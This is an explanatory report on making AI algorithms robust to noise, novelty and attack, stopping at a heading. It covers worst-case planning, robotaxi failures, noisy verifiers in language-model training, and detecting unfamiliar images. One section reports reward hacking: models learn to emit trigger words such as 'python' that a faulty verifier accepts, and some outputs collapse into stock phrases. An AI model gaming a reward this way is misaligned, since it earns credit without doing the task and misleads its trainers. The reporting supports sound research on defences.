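# Making Learning, Reasoning and Planning Algorithms Robust to Noise, Novelty and Attack

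## What robustness means for learning, reasoning and planning

Robustness in computing is the degree to which a system keeps its performance when its inputs, task or surroundings change. The word applies to any software, but it comes up most often with artificial intelligence, because AI systems that do very well under the conditions their designers had in mind can fail abruptly outside them. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from the Computing Community Consortium, describes performance "cliffs", where a seemingly incidental change makes performance collapse with little warning and the system may give wrong answers with high confidence.

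This report covers three kinds of algorithm. A learning algorithm works out a rule from examples. A spam filter, for instance, starts with thousands of messages that people have marked as junk or not junk, and adjusts itself until it can sort new ones. A reasoning algorithm derives conclusions from facts and rules that people have written down. For example, a program can check whether a school's exam timetable puts a pupil in two rooms at once. A planning algorithm, such as the route finder in a car, looks for a series of actions that reaches a goal.

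A self-driving car uses learning to recognise pedestrians, reasoning to infer who has right of way, and planning to choose a path. It can also encounter noise, novelty and attack.

Noise means errors in data, feedback or observations that nobody introduced to cause harm. For example, a position reading may be off by half a metre, or dust may blur a camera's view of lane markings.

Novelty means a situation, class of object or rule that the system's training or model did not cover. Two failures of Waymo's robotaxis in November 2026 may be examples. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A week later, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because several cars could not handle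 flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Outsiders cannot tell whether the cars' training lacked such scenes or had too few of them, so novelty is a reasonable guess at the cause, but unconfirmed.

An adversary is a person or program that chooses inputs to make a system fail. Researchers have altered the images reaching a car's vision system so that the car swerved into the oncoming lane, or the software mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Both examples come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST.

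The distinction between noise, novelty and attack matters because their remedies differ. Random errors tend to cancel out as data accumulates, but an adversary chooses errors that add up. More data from familiar roads does little to help a car handle a new kind of road.

A claim that a system withstands attack needs a threat model, which specifies the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues divide the goals into stopping a service from working, making it give wrong outputs, and extracting private information. Capabilities range from sending queries and reading the answers to changing the training data or the source code. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works internally, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to test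 a defence against the strongest opponent. For the same reason, they use adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

### The worst case, and a limit on it

The usual way to put all this into mathematics is to imagine an opponent. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, an address as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, presents it as a game. Let *x* be the decision, *u* the circumstances that the decision-maker does not control, *U* the set of circumstances that count as possible, and *J*(*x*, *u*) the value of the result. The minimax objective is then

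max over *x* of [ min over *u* ∈ *U* of *J*(*x*, *u*) ]

Each decision has a worst result among the circumstances that *U* allows, and the objective selects the decision whose worst result is best. When the quantity is an error, which should be small, "max" and "min" swap places, and that version gives the objective its name. Learning theory uses the same idea. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021), for example, models robust learning by replacing the ordinary error with the largest error over a fixed set of altered inputs.

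A small example shows what goes wrong. A baker makes *x*₁ batches of bread and *x*₂ batches of cake a day, and earns 10 on each batch. Bread takes 1 hour of oven time and 2 hours of labour; cake takes 2 hours of oven time and 1 of labour. The bakery has 12 hours of each. So the baker wants to

maximise 10*x*₁ + 10*x*₂, subject to *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ ≤ 12 (oven) and 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 12 (labour).

The best plan is 4 batches of each, for a profit of 80. It uses every hour of both resources, which leaves no slack if a batch takes longer than expected. If cake turns out to need 3 hours in the oven, the plan needs 16 oven hours and the bakery has only 12. Dietterich makes the general point that an optimum often lies on the boundary of what the model permits, where the model is most likely to be wrong.

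If an opponent can lengthen each of the four times by up to 1 hour, the baker must plan for bread to take 2 and 3 hours and cake to take 3 and 2, so the best safe plan falls to 2.4 batches of each and a profit of 48. If the opponent can add up to 9 hours to each time, the safe profit is about 11. With no limit, the only safe plan is to bake nothing. The minimax objective is therefore of little use against an unlimited opponent, who can ruin any worthwhile plan. The same problem arises in learning. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) observes that, for natural learning methods, an adversary who can change every label in the training data controls every prediction.

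A perturbation budget fixes this by limiting how much the adversary may change in total. Each time can still overrun by up to 1 hour, but the four overruns together can't exceed *B* hours. If *B* is less than 4, the adversary can no longer make all four times overrun by the full hour, though it can still concentrate the delay where it does the most damage.

| Budget *B* (hours) | Batches of each product | Guaranteed profit |
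|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 3.43 | 68.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 or more | 2.4 | 48 |

Up to *B* = 2, the guaranteed profit is 240/(3 + *B*). For larger budgets it stays at 48, because the opponent has already added the full hour to both times that draw on one resource. Dietterich recommends solving the problem for a range of budgets to see how much profit each degree of safety costs. When linear constraints describe the uncertainty, the budgeted problem is still a linear programme, so a computer can solve it easily. Somebody still has to choose *B* by judging how much is likely to go wrong, and the value of the guarantee depends on that judgement.

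### What the model leaves out

The baker knew that the times might slip. Dietterich calls uncertainty that a system represents and can reason about "known unknowns". "Unknown unknowns" are aspects of the world that the system's model omits, such as an oven fire or a new law against selling cake.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows how close the two can be. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights in one day, according to *Waymo's Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). A broken light was a known unknown, and the cars mostly handled it. But a car would sometimes request a confirmation check first. With nearly a third of the city dark, these requests piled up, the answers came late, and waiting cars added to the jams. The procedure dated from Waymo's early deployment and had worked in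 smaller outages, but apparently nobody had planned for so many requests at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and that a failed traffic light ought to be routine for a self-driving car.

Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the slides of a talk, concludes that "We must deliberately oversimplify our models!" and gives two reasons for not putting everything into a model. First, it is impossible, because nobody can list every precondition of an action (the car will start if it has fuel, a charged battery, and no potato in the tail pipe) or every consequence. Second, it would be unwise. As a rough rule, a learned model's error rate rises with the complexity of the model and falls with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data.

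The address then lists eight ideas for coping. Four concern the known unknowns:

1. Robust optimisation: choose the option that does best against an opponent with a budget.
2. Regularisation: penalise complicated models during training, so that they do not merely memorise the examples.
3. Risk-sensitive objectives: judge a plan by its bad outcomes and not only by its average.
4. Robust inference: draw conclusions that hold across a whole set of probability models.

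The other four concern the unknown unknowns:

5. Detecting model failure: notice that a situation does not fit the model before acting on it.
6. Causal models: learn what produces what, since causes carry over to new settings better than correlations do.
7. Portfolios: keep several methods, so that another is there when one fails.
8. Expanding the model: add knowledge, while checking that each addition does not bring in new errors.

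The ideas for known unknowns have more in common than their names suggest. Regularisation, for example, adds a penalty for complexity to the training error, with a weight λ that the designer tunes. Dietterich recounts that Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved in 2009 that, for one kind of classifier, the linear support vector machine, this is the same as training against an opponent who may shift the training examples, and the seemingly arbitrary λ is the total distance the opponent may shift them.

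The remaining four have nothing similar in common. A minimax objective requires a specified set *U*, and unknown unknowns are the possibilities nobody included in *U*. An adversary who stays within the stated budget is a known unknown, however clever, but one who finds an attack the threat model omits is an unknown unknown.

Jensen and colleagues divide the subject differently, by what a system does when conditions change. A system is invariant to a change if it ignores it, as when a car drives the same way whatever the light or temperature. It is responsive if it reacts with behaviour that its designers built in, as when a car slows down because snow hides the road. It is adaptive if it alters itself and retains something for the next occasion; a car might learn from experience how wind-driven dust affects its braking. One system can combine all three. Other things being equal, Jensen and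 colleagues prefer invariant systems, because these lose no time in adjusting, but they expect responsive and adaptive systems to handle a wider range of changes. Their white paper does not cover adversaries, who make adaptation riskier because the system can learn from inputs that an attacker has chosen.

### Testing, proving, and robust to what

Suppose one of the baker's times overruns on one day in twenty. The plan of 4 and 4 then works on 95 per cent of days, so it would score well on an average-case test, which runs a system on a sample of ordinary situations and reports the mean. The same plan would fail a worst-case test, which searches for the allowed change that does the most harm, because it has no spare time. Both results are correct because the tests measure different things, and which one matters depends on whether someone is trying to cause an overrun.

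Worst-case tests, though, reveal only the failures that the search is good enough to find, so when an attack fails, the system may be sound or the attack may be weak. A certificate settles the question with a proof. For example, the plan of 3 and 3 normally needs 9 hours of oven time and 9 of labour. The baker makes 3 batches of each product, so overruns within a budget of 1 hour add at most 3 hours to either resource, for a total of at most 12. This calculation covers every overrun within the budget, including those that nobody tried. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes the equivalent for a classifier, which is a guarantee that the classification stays the same for any input within a certain range. Such proofs are scarce. Vassilev and colleagues write that most defences for machine learning rest on the observation that they seem to work, and that a new attack may defeat them.

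A claim of robustness, like a certificate, holds only within certain limits, even when they are unstated. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) argues that such a claim is meaningful only if it specifies four things: what should stay stable, what changes, how far it may change, and how much instability is tolerable. For a program that detects COVID-19 in X-rays, these might be its accuracy, the make of X-ray machine, a list of makes, and a loss of two percentage points. The choice of what should stay stable can even reverse the verdict. A car that drives the same way in all road conditions is robust if judged by its delivery times, but not if judged by its passengers' safety, since it drives no more carefully on ice.

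Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, shows that no useful program can meet one natural demand for robustness everywhere. Suppose that whenever a program for reading handwritten digits reads an image as a 2, it must also read every realistic image within some fixed distance as a 2. Suppose also that gradual changes can turn any realistic image into any other, with a realistic image at every step. Start from an image the program reads as a 2 and move towards a 3 in steps shorter than the fixed distance. The program must read each successive image as a 2, including the 3. It can therefore meet the requirement only by calling every realistic image a 2, or none. Hornischer's main theorem derives a similar result from four general principles, without the assumption about gradual changes. Letting the safe distance vary from image to image avoids this result, but Hornischer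 considers that too weak, since the distance may shrink to almost nothing, and finds a probabilistic version more promising. Because some inputs will always lie close to a boundary, a useful claim of robustness gives the share of inputs that are safe as well as the safe distance.

The ten cases that follow, four of learning, two of reasoning and four of planning, were chosen based on these requirements. All have a defined task and a method of hardening the system, and all but the robotaxi incidents have measured results. Waymo's account of the power cut lists the changes the company is making but gives no figures for their effect.

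## Training a language model with an unreliable grader

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, first learns to predict text. Developers then often train it further on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding exercises, and reward it for answers that pass. The checking program, or verifier, makes mistakes, and the model learns from those as well. The harm depends on the kind of mistake, and a theory older than language models covers the simplest kind.

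### Labels that are wrong at random

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) describes a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller for a while. The official sometimes overlooks a hidden stash, or blames a traveller for contraband somebody else planted. Suppose each verdict is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. There may be no rule that fits all the examples, so the official should choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest.

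To see why this works, take a rule that is wrong about a share *d* of travellers. It disagrees with a recorded verdict when the rule is wrong and the verdict right, or the other way round, which happens at a rate of

*d*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*)*e* = *e* + *d*(1 − 2*e*)

With *e* = 0.2, a perfect rule disagrees with 20 per cent of the verdicts, and a rule that is wrong about one traveller in ten disagrees with 26 per cent. This gap can be detected with enough travellers. It shrinks as *e* approaches one half, and the number of examples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. At one half the gap disappears, because the verdicts carry no information.

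Errors that an adversary chooses are much harder to tolerate than random ones. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li that, for a wide range of problems, no algorithm can succeed once the share of malicious errors reaches the learner's target error rate. A learner that aims to be wrong at most 5 per cent of the time can tolerate almost 50 per cent random errors, but not 5 per cent malicious ones.

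*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) allows false positives and false negatives in the labels to occur at different rates. A learner who knows both rates can adjust its loss (the number that measures how bad a prediction is) so that the adjusted loss, averaged over the noisy labels, equals the original loss on the true ones. The adjustment divides by 1 minus the sum of the two rates. On an artificial dataset, the paper's methods exceeded 88 per cent accuracy with 40 per cent of the labels wrong.

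### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, repeats four steps:

1. Sample: the model writes several answers to the same question.
2. Score: the verifier gives each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. Compare: the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
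4. Update: the program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely.

The most common version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, and the verifier gives the one right answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one of the wrong answers, both accepted answers get an advantage of 1 and the other two −1. Training then reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one, and reinforces the right one less than before. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing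 from the question.

### How often verifiers err

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compares 58 studies of verifier errors. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting right answers (false negatives), for example when the key has "1/2" and the model wrote "0.5". In mathematics, at least 99 per cent of the answers that such checkers accept are right, but they accept only 86 to 93 per cent of right answers. In general science, they accept only 35 to 58 per cent of right answers. The rate also depends heavily on the checker's settings. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

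Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, tend to give false positives, because a wrong program can pass if no test covers the case where it fails. On 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Tests written by language models can also reject correct programs. In one audit, 61.9 per cent of them rejected the correct fix. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject depends on what it checks and who built it. Even a formal proof checker verifies only the statement it receives, which may not be the one its user meant.

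Language models that act as judges usually accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one such judge accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers on the same problems and rejected 10.4 per cent of right ones. Some judges approve answers with no content, such as a single colon or a stock opening phrase. Such answers raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o, both older models.

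### Why the sign of one number matters

Let *a* be the false-positive rate and *b* the false-negative rate. A right answer earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong answer earns *a*. The difference is

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is also the number that Natarajan and colleagues divide by, and when the two rates are equal it becomes Angluin and Laird's 1 − 2*e*. For the two MATH-500 verifiers above, *J* is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the judge.

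Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what *J* does to GRPO. Suppose the model answers a question wrongly with probability *p*. The average reward is then (1 − *b*) − *Jp*. A right answer beats this average by *Jp* and a wrong one falls short of it by *J*(1 − *p*). After division by the standard deviation σ, their advantages differ by *J*/σ. In an idealised model with many small updates and a learning rate *k*, the probability of a wrong answer changes at the rate

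d*p*/d*t* = −*k* (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines whether *p* rises or falls. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is negative, they take over, because the verifier rewards them more than right ones. If it is zero, the model drifts. The formula also gives no change at *p* = 1, because a model that never produces a right answer leaves no right answers for training to reinforce.

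A verifier with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1 has *J* = 0.7. If the model is wrong 80 per cent of the time, the average reward is 0.34 and σ is 0.47, so right answers have an expected advantage of 1.18 and wrong ones −0.30. A perfect verifier would give 2 and −0.5, so the noise weakens the training signal without changing its direction.

Someone who knows the two rates can correct the reward *r* by replacing it with

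(*r* − 0.2) / 0.7

An accepted answer now gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. The verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers, so their average reward is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. It accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers, so their average reward is 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. These averages are exactly the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

The correction has to be applied after GRPO normalizes the rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes any correction that only shifts and scales the rewards. The correction also magnifies chance variation. At *J* = 0.1, it puts the two possible rewards 10 apart instead of 1, so averaging out the errors takes far more samples.

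### Does noise slow training or spoil it?

Rad and colleagues tested the formula on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that solved 12.8 per cent of a set of Python problems before training. They flipped a perfect verifier's scores at random, at fixed rates, and trained the model for 1,410 steps. The test scores are averages over five runs, on 594 problems held out from training.

| *J* | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
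|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction occurs at *J* = 0, as the formula predicts. The two rows with *J* = 0.3 also suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues conclude that, while *J* is positive, noise affects only the speed of learning, so the noisy runs should catch up with enough extra steps. The experiment is consistent with this but cannot confirm it, because it stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind.

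Their own analysis has an important exception, which applies when developers add a penalty that holds the model close to its original behaviour, as many do. The model then settles where the penalty balances the reward. A lower *J* moves that point closer to the original behaviour, and more training does not make up the difference. This may explain part of a result by El Mansouri and colleagues, who used such a penalty and a fixed number of passes. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered their models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

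Lv and colleagues randomly reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent, even though *J* is 0.4 at that rate and the formula predicts only slower learning.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) objects to treating a rule-based verifier's errors as random, because a verifier with a wrong answer key rejects the right answer every time. The paper also re-examines a dataset from Shao and colleagues, who had reported that a model trained only on wrong answer keys came within 5 per cent of one trained on correct keys. In a random sample of 20 supposedly wrong keys, 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had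 failed to recognise the same answer in another format, so the verifier's false negatives had put some correct labels into the "noisy" dataset.

Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, then used a symbolic checker, a second model and manual inspection to find the answer keys that matched one. They removed 16.4 per cent of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems whose keys really were wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on these problems than after training on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Even with only 10 per cent of the keys wrong, scores fell by an average of 1.5 points, and the drop grew to 9.8 points when all the keys were wrong.

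The wrong keys were mistakes that the same model had made earlier, so the model could easily reproduce them. During training it earned an average reward 149 per cent higher on these keys than on correct ones, and explored fewer alternatives. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates wrong keys by whether the model ever produces the answer they contain. If it never does, all its attempts score 0 and the question is merely wasted, but if it sometimes does, the training reinforces the mistake.

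Real errors by human annotators also make trained models perform worse. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models performed 5.7 to 12.1 per cent worse when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Memorization may be part of the reason. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of MATH-500, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. This complicates much of the literature, because Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a model, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. Memorization is less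 of a concern for Zhu and Kang's result than for most, because they also tested on contest problems published after the model's last update.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these findings by asking whether the model can exploit the error. It can't exploit a random error, because no way of writing an answer makes the error more likely. A wrong answer in the answer key rewards a mistake on one question, which lowers accuracy gradually. But if the verifier accepts any answer with a certain feature, the model can learn to produce that feature in every answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task.

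The best evidence comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can mark perfectly, and introduced one fault at a time into the verifier. They then tested each model on 500 new sums.

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
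| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6 per cent of the sums under the same sampling settings, so the "python" fault destroyed an ability that the model already had. Random errors also did harm, as OLMo3-7B's drop to 80.0 per cent shows, but far less than the "python" fault.

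*J* alone would not have predicted the collapse. The faulty verifier never rejected a right answer, so *b* was 0 and *J* = 1 − *a* could not fall below zero. Under the formula, then, learning might stall but should not reverse. However, the formula assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance. Here, wrong answers containing "python" always passed, and the same word worked on every question, whereas each right answer required a new calculation.

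The two words had such different effects because they came with different kinds of answer. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" still did the sum more or less as before, while one that learned to write "python" produced something resembling computer code, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage. They score the untrained model's answers with a perfect verifier, then average the advantages of those that contain the trigger. A negative value means that answers with the trigger are usually worse than the rest.

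They then tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate training run for each. "Reason step by" was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage; the model eventually repeated its instructions endlessly, and accuracy fell to 2 per cent. "To the result" was about as common but was associated with good answers, and accuracy levelled off at 68 per cent. "Let me verify" was also associated with bad answers but was rarer, and the model stopped using it and reached 89 per cent accuracy.

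The verifier's error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of how good the trained model will be. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models. The reliability of the trigger also matters. When writing "python" earned the reward only half the time, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B did not exploit it, probably because a right answer earned the reward every time. A model can learn to exploit a trigger only if it sometimes produces it, so an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python" trained normally.

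False negatives were much less dangerous in this experiment, even extreme ones. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues introduced their faults deliberately, in a simple task, but Gupta and Joshi report similar collapses with faults that arose naturally. In a run by Zhao and colleagues with a language model as judge, 94.26 per cent of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Li, Wu and Liu trained a model on maths problems ten times against another judge, and five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. However, models do not exploit every natural fault. Zhang trained a model on programming exercises with leaky unit tests. The leaks inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but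 barely changed accuracy on other problems, and the share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps.

### Remedies, and the errors they were tested on

Reward correction suits errors that occur at a steady rate. Cai and colleagues developed a version that needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimated during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, this version raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected right answers in certain formats. It added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. Zhu and Kang tried the same method with half of the answer key wrong and supplied the true error rates, but neither it nor four other variants of GRPO brought a consistent gain. All five stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on a correct key. An average rate helps little when the verifier always misjudges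 some questions and never misjudges others. Gupta and Joshi found no test of reward correction against an error that the model could exploit.

The remedy that worked for wrong answer keys was to find the errors and fix or remove them. For ordinary classification, many methods can find label errors automatically. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared them on images and tables with both artificial and real label errors, and no method was best in every case. The most reliable one averages a network's predictions over the whole of training and flags examples where the average strongly favours a label other than the given one. It relies on networks tending to learn the general pattern before they memorise the wrong labels.

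Sample selection uses the same tendency during training. Co-Teaching, for instance, learns mainly from examples whose labels already fit the network's predictions. Such methods can fail when label errors depend on the example itself. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) blurred or otherwise damaged images and had a pool of classifiers label them, so that a low-contrast dog might be labelled a cat. Co-Teaching and a related method, DivideMix, then failed in ways they did not at similar error rates when the errors came from unreliable labellers.

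Yang and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. Their method replaces a label with the model's own most frequent answer if that answer has stayed the same over time and its share is growing. They tested it with 10 to 90 per cent of the labels wrong. When half the labels were wrong answers that the model would never give, Qwen3-4B averaged 44.9 per cent on six maths benchmarks with the method and 36.1 per cent without it. When only 10 per cent were wrong, the gain was 0.4 points. Across all noise levels, the gain averaged 3.6 points for wrong labels of this kind and 3.9 points for wrong labels that the model could reproduce. The risk is that the model's most frequent answer is wrong, as it was for 73 per cent of the questions from a hard 2024 contest in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite.

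A more accurate verifier addresses the source of the problem but does not always produce a better model. Xu and colleagues had a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6 per cent longer. They tested it against natural false negatives but did not report how many false positives the second verifier introduced. That matters because Huang and colleagues found that a judge they had fine-tuned to be more accurate could be hacked, and the true performance of the model being trained began to diverge from its reward after about 450 steps.

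Defences against exploitable errors are the least tested. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried one during training, each on a single task or a few models. Li, Wu and Liu searched for phrases that fooled their judge and retrained it to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 8.75 to 31 per cent of the time.

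Egashira and colleagues instead used a perfect verifier at regular intervals. Doing so at one step in ten was enough to recover most of the accuracy that the models had lost to "Certainly" or to near misses. To prevent the collapse with "python", they needed the perfect verifier at every second step, which is expensive, and a perfect verifier may not exist. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to give the right answer along with it.

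## An image classifier that meets species it was never taught

A classifier trained on perfectly labelled images can still fail on something that none of its labels describes. Dietterich's research team at Oregon State University encountered this problem with insects. The US Environmental Protection Agency surveys the insects in freshwater streams every year to monitor the streams' health, and experts have to identify each specimen at least to its genus, which is slow. The team trained a computer vision system to do this for 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies, and it did well on test images of those groups. But a net in a real stream also picks up leaves, twigs, worms and insects from outside those groups.

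The system could not answer "none of these". Training had divided the space of all possible images into 54 regions, one for each group of insects, so even a picture of a twig had to fall into one of them. A neural network has the same limitation. It calculates a score, or logit, for each class, and a function called softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

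The network's probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. Suppose there are three classes, and a clear photo of a mayfly gets logits of 5, 1 and 1. The network then gives "mayfly" a probability of 96 per cent. A twig that looks only faintly like a mayfly, and even less like the other classes, might get 1, −3 and −3. The network would again give "mayfly" a probability of 96 per cent.

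Dietterich's group tried letting the system abstain when its confidence was low. The equal error rate was over 20 per cent, meaning that at the confidence threshold where the two error rates matched, the system rejected more than a fifth of the insects from species it was trained on and accepted more than a fifth of all other objects.

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 specimens, 10 per cent of them novel, and both error rates are 20 per cent. The system rejects 180 of the 900 known specimens and 80 of the 100 novel ones, so an expert has to go through 260 rejects to find 80 novel specimens. The other 740 include 20 novel ones, or 2.7 per cent, down from 10 per cent in the full sample. But the survey has lost 180 good identifications, and its counts will be skewed if the system rejects some groups more often than others. If only 1 per cent of the specimens were novel, the expert would have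 to go through 206 rejects to find 8 novel ones.

### Four ways to detect an unfamiliar image

Research on this problem goes by two names, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection. Han, Wang and Vaze point out that both test whether a classifier can detect inputs unlike those in its training set. Most methods give each image a score and reject those that fall below a threshold. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Al Azad and Ibrahim, 2025) writes the score as *s*(*x*) and the threshold as τ, so the detector accepts an image if *s*(*x*) ≥ τ. Developers typically set τ so that 95 per cent of known images pass. This requires no novel images, but it doesn't show how many novel images will also pass.

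The simplest score is the classifier's highest probability, or confidence. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that a threshold on this probability helped somewhat but did not solve the problem. Another possible score is the highest logit, which would separate the mayfly (5) from the twig (1) in the example above.

Another option is a separate anomaly detector that screens each input before the classifier sees it. Dietterich's group tested one on letters of the alphabet. The detector, an isolation forest, flags data points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. It learned from examples of A and B, and then had to reject the letters C to Z. To miss fewer than 5 per cent of the novel letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

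Distance-based methods use the network's features, the numbers it computes from an image just before the logits. One version stores the features of every training image and measures how far a new image is from its *k*-th nearest neighbour. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies. Both depend on images of the same class forming tight clusters. Al Azad and Ibrahim show that wrong training labels break up these clusters, and that methods for noisy labels, such as Co-Teaching, do little to fix this because they correct the predictions and not the features.

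Conformal prediction gives a list of possible labels instead of a single answer. For a 90 per cent guarantee, it could work like this:

1. Set aside 99 labelled images that the classifier did not train on.
2. Score how badly each image fits its true label, for example as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave that label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new image, list every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

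The list will contain the true label at least 90 per cent of the time, however bad the classifier is, although a bad classifier will produce long lists. This is because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 images is equally likely. It is an average over all images, so the lists can omit the true label much more often for a rare species.

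The guarantee fails for a novel species because the classifier has no correct label to put on the list. The list may be empty, which would be a useful warning, but this is not guaranteed. In the test with letters, the anomaly detector performed better than conformal prediction. When the species are known but the setting is new, a correction may be possible. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled images from the new setting to make this correction, and tests the method on images from wildlife cameras new to the classifier.

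### Detecting what is missing

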